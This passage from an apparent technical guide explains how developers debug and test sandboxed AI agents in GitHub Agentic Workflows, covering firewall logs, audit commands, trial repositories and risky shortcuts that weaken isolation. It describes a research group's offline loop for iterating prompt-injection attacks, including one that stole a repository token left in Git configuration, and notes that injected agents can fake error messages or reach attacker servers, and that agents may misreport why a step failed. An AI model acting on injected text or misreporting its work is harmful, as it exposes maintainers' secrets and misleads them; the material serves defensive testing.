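For most purposes, though, it's enough to repeat the tests on the agent's patch. Staged writes help because they save the patch as a file before anything reaches the repository. A maintainer can apply that file to the same commit and run the tests as often as necessary without calling a model. In Docker's sample, anyone can run the new test with and without the one-line fix to see whether the fix works. GitHub recommends ordinary workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that needs interpretation.

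The team has to keep the patch for this to work, but GitHub deletes artifacts after a set time. GitHub's documentation has an example of a final job that copies them to another server. The copy should also include the starting commit, the lock file and the versions of the model and harness, because the patch alone doesn't show how the agent produced it.

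## How do developers test and debug an isolated agent?

Suppose the agent fixing the date bug ends its run with a comment saying it didn't run the tests because it couldn't install the project's dependencies. GitHub may well show the run as successful, because every job finished. `npm install` ran in a container on a machine that no longer exists, so the developer has to work from the logs instead of running the command again and reading the error, as they would on a laptop.

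The agent's comment is weak evidence about the cause, because a model may attribute a failed download to the firewall without checking whether the firewall blocked anything.

### From the symptom to the cause

The developer should start with the command the agent ran. GitHub's *Debugging Workflows*, as of 21 September 2026, lists the files that a run of Agentic Workflows leaves behind, including `agent-stdio.log` (the agent's raw input and output), `prompt.txt` (the full prompt) and the firewall's `access.log` (a line for each connection). When an install fails, the agent's log and the firewall's log together usually narrow down the cause.

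| Cause | Agent's log | Firewall's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked domain | connection error from npm | `DENIED CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443` |
| Missing program | `npm: command not found` | no line for the registry |
| Absent credential | npm reports "unauthorized" or "not found" | `TCP_TUNNEL/200` and the registry's address |
| Time limit | output stops without an npm error | connections allowed |
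| Model's mistake | wrong command, invented package name or no attempt | depends on the command |

If the firewall blocked the registry, the author can allow either that domain or the whole `node` bundle, and then has to recompile the workflow. Recompiling is easy to forget because edits to the agent's written instructions take effect without it. An author who forgets will see the same failure again and may conclude that the domain wasn't the problem.

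A `DENIED` line explains a failure only if the failed step needed that domain. Many programs check for updates or send usage statistics, and blocking those requests does no harm. An installation can also fail when the registry is allowed, because a package's installation script may try to download a file from another, blocked domain.

The `TCP_TUNNEL/200` line means only that Squid opened an encrypted connection, not that the download succeeded. The line looks the same if the registry refuses every request, so the developer also needs to check npm's output. A "not found" error there doesn't prove that the package is missing, because registries often return it when someone requests a private package without logging in. The developer can find out whether the package exists by requesting it with a valid login outside the sandbox.

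A credential may be missing from the agent's container on purpose. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter*, by 24 October the compiler automatically excluded a variable if it could see that the value came from a stored secret. Workflow authors can list further variables to exclude. An `NPM_TOKEN` that works in an earlier step can therefore be missing from the agent's shell. This is stricter than GitHub's April description. If the model key were missing instead, the agent couldn't call the model at all, so it wouldn't get as far as writing a comment about npm.

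A "missing tool" may be a program, such as npm, that isn't on the agent's `PATH`, which a developer can check with `which npm`. In GitHub's list of common errors, though, "tool not found" refers to a tool that the workflow hasn't configured or whose MCP server failed to connect. The gateway's log, `gateway.jsonl`, helps diagnose that error. It doesn't record `npm install`, which bypasses the gateway, but it may contain the reason the agent tried to install the wrong package. For example, if the integrity filter removed a contributor's comment that gave the package's new name, the log records the removal.

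Several time limits can stop an install. Each tool call has a limit, and GitHub's October defaults allow 20 minutes for the agent's step and 60 minutes for its whole job. A watchdog also ends the agent's process if it stops printing after requesting a final output such as a comment or a pull request. If the agent posts a comment that it is starting work and then runs a long install that prints nothing, the watchdog can end the install while it is still making progress. The harness log then contains `post-result watchdog terminating idle process`, and the author can raise the limit.

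The conversation with the model can also end early. By default, the credential proxy allows 500 turns per run and blocks further requests after five cache misses in a row. The agent could then stop just after a successful install, and the developer would have to check the proxy's log because the cause wouldn't appear in npm's output or the list of domains.

### What the audit commands collect

`gh aw audit` gathers this evidence for one run. According to GitHub's *CLI Commands*, as of 24 November 2026, it downloads all the run's files by default. Its report covers allowed and blocked domains, failed MCP calls, the firewall's version and the status of each job. If the run failed before the agent started, for instance because a secret was missing, the report includes the underlying error. `gh aw logs` covers ten recent runs by default. It downloads only a compact summary of each run unless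 the user asks for more, so it is better for spotting a pattern than for explaining a single failure.

`gh aw audit` can also compare two runs. According to GitHub's *Auditing Workflows*, from September, the comparison lists new domains, domains that changed from allowed to blocked, and changes in tool calls and token use. If installs start failing after an upgrade, comparing runs is probably the quickest way to find a changed rule. But the comparison also picks up changes in the model's behavior, so a newly blocked domain may only mean that the agent tried something new.

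A third command, `gh aw doctor`, checks whether the secrets it finds in a workflow exist, but it can't confirm that their values work. It also looks for login errors in recent logs and treats them as inconclusive, because a workflow's own code can print the same text. Developers need the same caution with the agent's own log when strangers can influence the agent, because a prompt injection can make it print a convincing error message there. Squid's log is harder to fake because Squid writes it outside the agent's container.

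GitHub recommends starting to debug with the Copilot command-line program, an AI assistant that can download the logs, look for the cause and open a pull request with a fix. This saves time, but the logs may contain text written by a stranger, and the assistant runs on the developer's machine with the developer's login. A prompt injection that achieved nothing inside the sandbox could succeed against the assistant. For a suspicious run, it is safer to read the logs without an assistant or to run the assistant in its own sandbox.

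GitHub publishes an example workflow in which an agent audits each finished run and comments on the pull request. The example gives the agent direct write access to pull requests, which GitHub's strict mode forbids. Anyone who copies it should use a staged write instead.

### Four places to test a fix

Once developers have a likely cause, they can test a fix by sending a prompt to the model alone, running the agent in the same sandbox on a laptop, emulating the CI service locally, or running the real workflow in a test repository.

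| | Model alone | Sandbox on a laptop | Local CI emulator | Test repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event data | pasted into the prompt | supplied by hand | supplied as a file | real if the test creates a real event |
| Tokens and permissions | model key only | whatever the developer supplies | whatever the developer supplies | real job token, test secrets |
| Network rules | none | same allowlist, if copied | only if the firewall runs there | same as production |
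| Staged writes | none | the agent's request at most | depends on the token supplied | real, in the test repository |

A developer can find out whether the instructions are clear by prompting the model alone. For example, they can check that the model outputs the command to run the project's tests before it proposes a fix. But no commands run, so this test can reveal only some of the install failures caused by the model's own mistakes.

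Developers can test the network rules on a laptop without running a model. A copy of the firewall's project page on Ecosyste.ms shows how to run a single command behind the firewall with a list of allowed domains. The example uses a `curl` request to GitHub, but a developer could run `npm install` the same way. If the install fails with the same allowlist as in CI, the developer can correct the list and try again without waiting for an agent. The same command also works as a step in an ordinary workflow, where it runs with the hosted runner's tools.

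Running a full agent on a laptop can expose the developer's credentials, because GitHub's container gives the agent access to the home directory, which may contain SSH keys and cloud logins. A separate virtual machine avoids this. The laptop may also have programs or saved logins that the runner lacks, so an install that works on the laptop can still fail in CI. Running the harness with no sandbox is an even weaker test. GitHub's *Debugging GHE Cloud with Data Residency* cautions that a local Copilot session is not "a test of the workflow's engine".

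Local emulators such as the open-source program `act` run a workflow's jobs in containers on the developer's machine. Agentic Workflows compiles to an ordinary GitHub workflow, so an emulator could in principle run it. A local run can catch a misspelled step or a file that one job fails to pass to the next. But the developer writes the event file and usually supplies a personal token, so the run can't show which secrets and permissions GitHub would give a fork's pull request. The write job fails without a write token, but may open a real pull request if given a real one. The firewall would also have to start its own containers from inside the emulated runner, which may behave differently from a hosted machine.

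GitHub's own testing commands run the workflow on GitHub. `gh aw trial` creates a temporary private repository, installs the workflow there and saves the results. GitHub's *TrialOps*, from June, explains that the command can copy another repository's contents into the trial repository and give the agent the URL of a real issue. Pull requests and comments then appear in the trial repository instead of the project. The command can also run the workflow directly in a repository the developer chooses, where it creates real issues and pull requests.

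A trial still differs from production. The June documentation describes starting the workflow manually with GitHub's `workflow_dispatch` trigger, which doesn't test whether a new issue or a fork's pull request would start it. GitHub also warns that an isolated trial repository can't validate the production repository's secrets, approval settings or trigger policy.

Testing in a private repository can hide another bug. GitHub automatically filters strangers' text only in public repositories, so unless the author sets the filter level explicitly, an agent may be able to read a stranger's issue in the private trial but not in the public project. The trial then succeeds, but in production the agent reports that it has nothing to work on.

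To test with the production settings, a developer can push the compiled workflow to a branch and start it with `gh aw run --ref`. This works only if the default branch already has a file with the same name. For a new workflow, GitHub suggests merging a placeholder whose only job never runs. The branch's version can use the project's real secrets, so somebody should review it before anyone runs it.

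Developers can reduce the risk by compiling the test version with `gh aw compile --dry-run`. The built-in write jobs then only preview their changes, and custom jobs become placeholders without credentials. The compiler rejects workflows with some other custom parts, such as the developer's own MCP servers, so this mode can't test them. In `gh aw trial` and `gh aw run`, `--dry-run` only previews the command and doesn't run the workflow.

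### GitInject's fast loop and its live check

Isbarov and colleagues had the same problem of slow tests when they developed the attacks for GitInject. Each live attempt needed a new repository and a real workflow run, which typically took 60 to 120 seconds and used up runner minutes. They therefore built an offline loop that takes under five seconds per attempt:

1. A program reads the workflow file and extracts the prompt.
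2. It fills in the values that GitHub would supply, such as the pull request's title and description.
3. It sends the finished prompt directly to the model.
4. A small function checks whether the expected output appears in the reply, and the result guides the next version of the attack.

When a version looks promising, the researchers run it once on GitHub. Trying 40 versions of a prompt would take a developer 40 to 80 minutes with live runs, but at most 200 seconds with the offline loop, plus up to two minutes for the live check. Even if several promising versions failed live, the developer would save most of that time. The saving is probably larger for agents that build and test code, since their live runs take longer.

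The loop works only if the workflow file contains the prompt and GitHub supplies the values for its placeholders. The loop apparently omits what the harness adds, such as the system prompt and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, so it probably can't test injection through configuration files.

The loop also doesn't run any commands. A model can produce the right command and still steal nothing, for example if it tries to print a token that Bubblewrap has removed from the environment, or to send data with `curl` to a blocked address. A test of the model alone would count both as successful thefts. The sandbox or the network rules stopped three simpler attempts before the researchers found the token that the checkout step leaves in the Git configuration.

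Offline tests can also miss network restrictions during ordinary development. A developer might improve the prompt until the model answers with `npm install` every time and the fast offline test passes, but the first live run would still fail if the package registry weren't on the allowlist.

If a workflow serves outsiders, at least one live check should come from a second account's fork. Like the attack GitInject discarded, a harmless workflow may start from the owner's account but not from a fork, and maintainers who test only from their own accounts won't notice the failure.

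### When developers weaken the isolation

A full run in the earlier worked example takes almost 15 minutes, so a developer who guesses wrong four times about the failed install loses almost an hour. GitHub's tools allow several quicker ways to make the error go away.

The bluntest way to debug an isolated agent is to set `sandbox.agent: false`. According to GitHub's April 2026 documentation, this turns off the agent's firewall but leaves the MCP gateway running. GitHub advises using it only when necessary. If a failed install then works, something about the sandbox was in the way, but the cause could have been the network rules, a missing file or a removed variable. A developer can find a blocked domain in the firewall's log without exposing anything. If the test is still needed, it is safer to run it in a trial repository with harmless input and a model key that has a low spending limit.

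Developers can also widen the allowlist. Strict mode, which is on by default, rejects wildcard domains and requires explicit network settings. An undated copy of GitHub's instructions for authors describes using `strict: false` to turn these rules off for development and testing. Turning strict mode off also lets the author give the agent direct write permissions, which aren't needed to fix a failed download.

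Adding domains to the allowlist one at a time is safer, but only if the developer knows why the agent requested each one. A prompt-injected agent that tries to reach an attacker's server also produces a `DENIED` line, so a developer who adds every blocked domain until the errors stop could allow that server.

The third shortcut is to give the agent a real token, which GitHub has made harder. The compiler keeps known secrets out of the agent's container and requires explicit approval when someone adds a new secret to a workflow it has compiled before. GitHub's commands for storing secrets also reject the kind of token a developer gets by logging in to GitHub's command-line program. That token often gives access to everything the developer can reach, so copying it into a workflow would be much worse than the failed install. GitHub also tells AI assistants not to copy it, presumably because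 an assistant trying to repair a workflow might do so.

These checks don't stop an author from writing a token to a file that the agent can read. Trials need a real model key. In September 2025, GitHub Next's *CLI Commands* listed an option to run a trial with API keys from the developer's machine, but the November 2026 list doesn't include it. If the trial repository lacks a key, the command now prompts for one and uploads it. A separate key for trials limits the damage if something goes wrong, and the developer can have the command delete the repository afterwards.

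GitHub's documentation has no data on how often workflow authors use these shortcuts, but tests by Isbarov and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about the usual starting point. They tested five GitHub workflows taken almost unchanged from the vendors' published examples. In two, the agent could run any command, and in four, the checkout step left the repository token on disk. So some projects may have weak isolation because they copied an example, without anyone deciding to switch a protection off.

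Researchers could get a rough count by searching public workflow files for `agent: false` and `strict: false`, much as Isbarov and colleagues counted the files that use each vendor's action. The search would miss private repositories and changes that developers reversed after debugging, and it wouldn't show why anyone chose the setting. An organization can get a better count for its own projects with the `--no-firewall` option of `gh aw logs`, which presumably selects the runs that took place without the firewall. A reviewer could then check whether each run was still meant to be a test.
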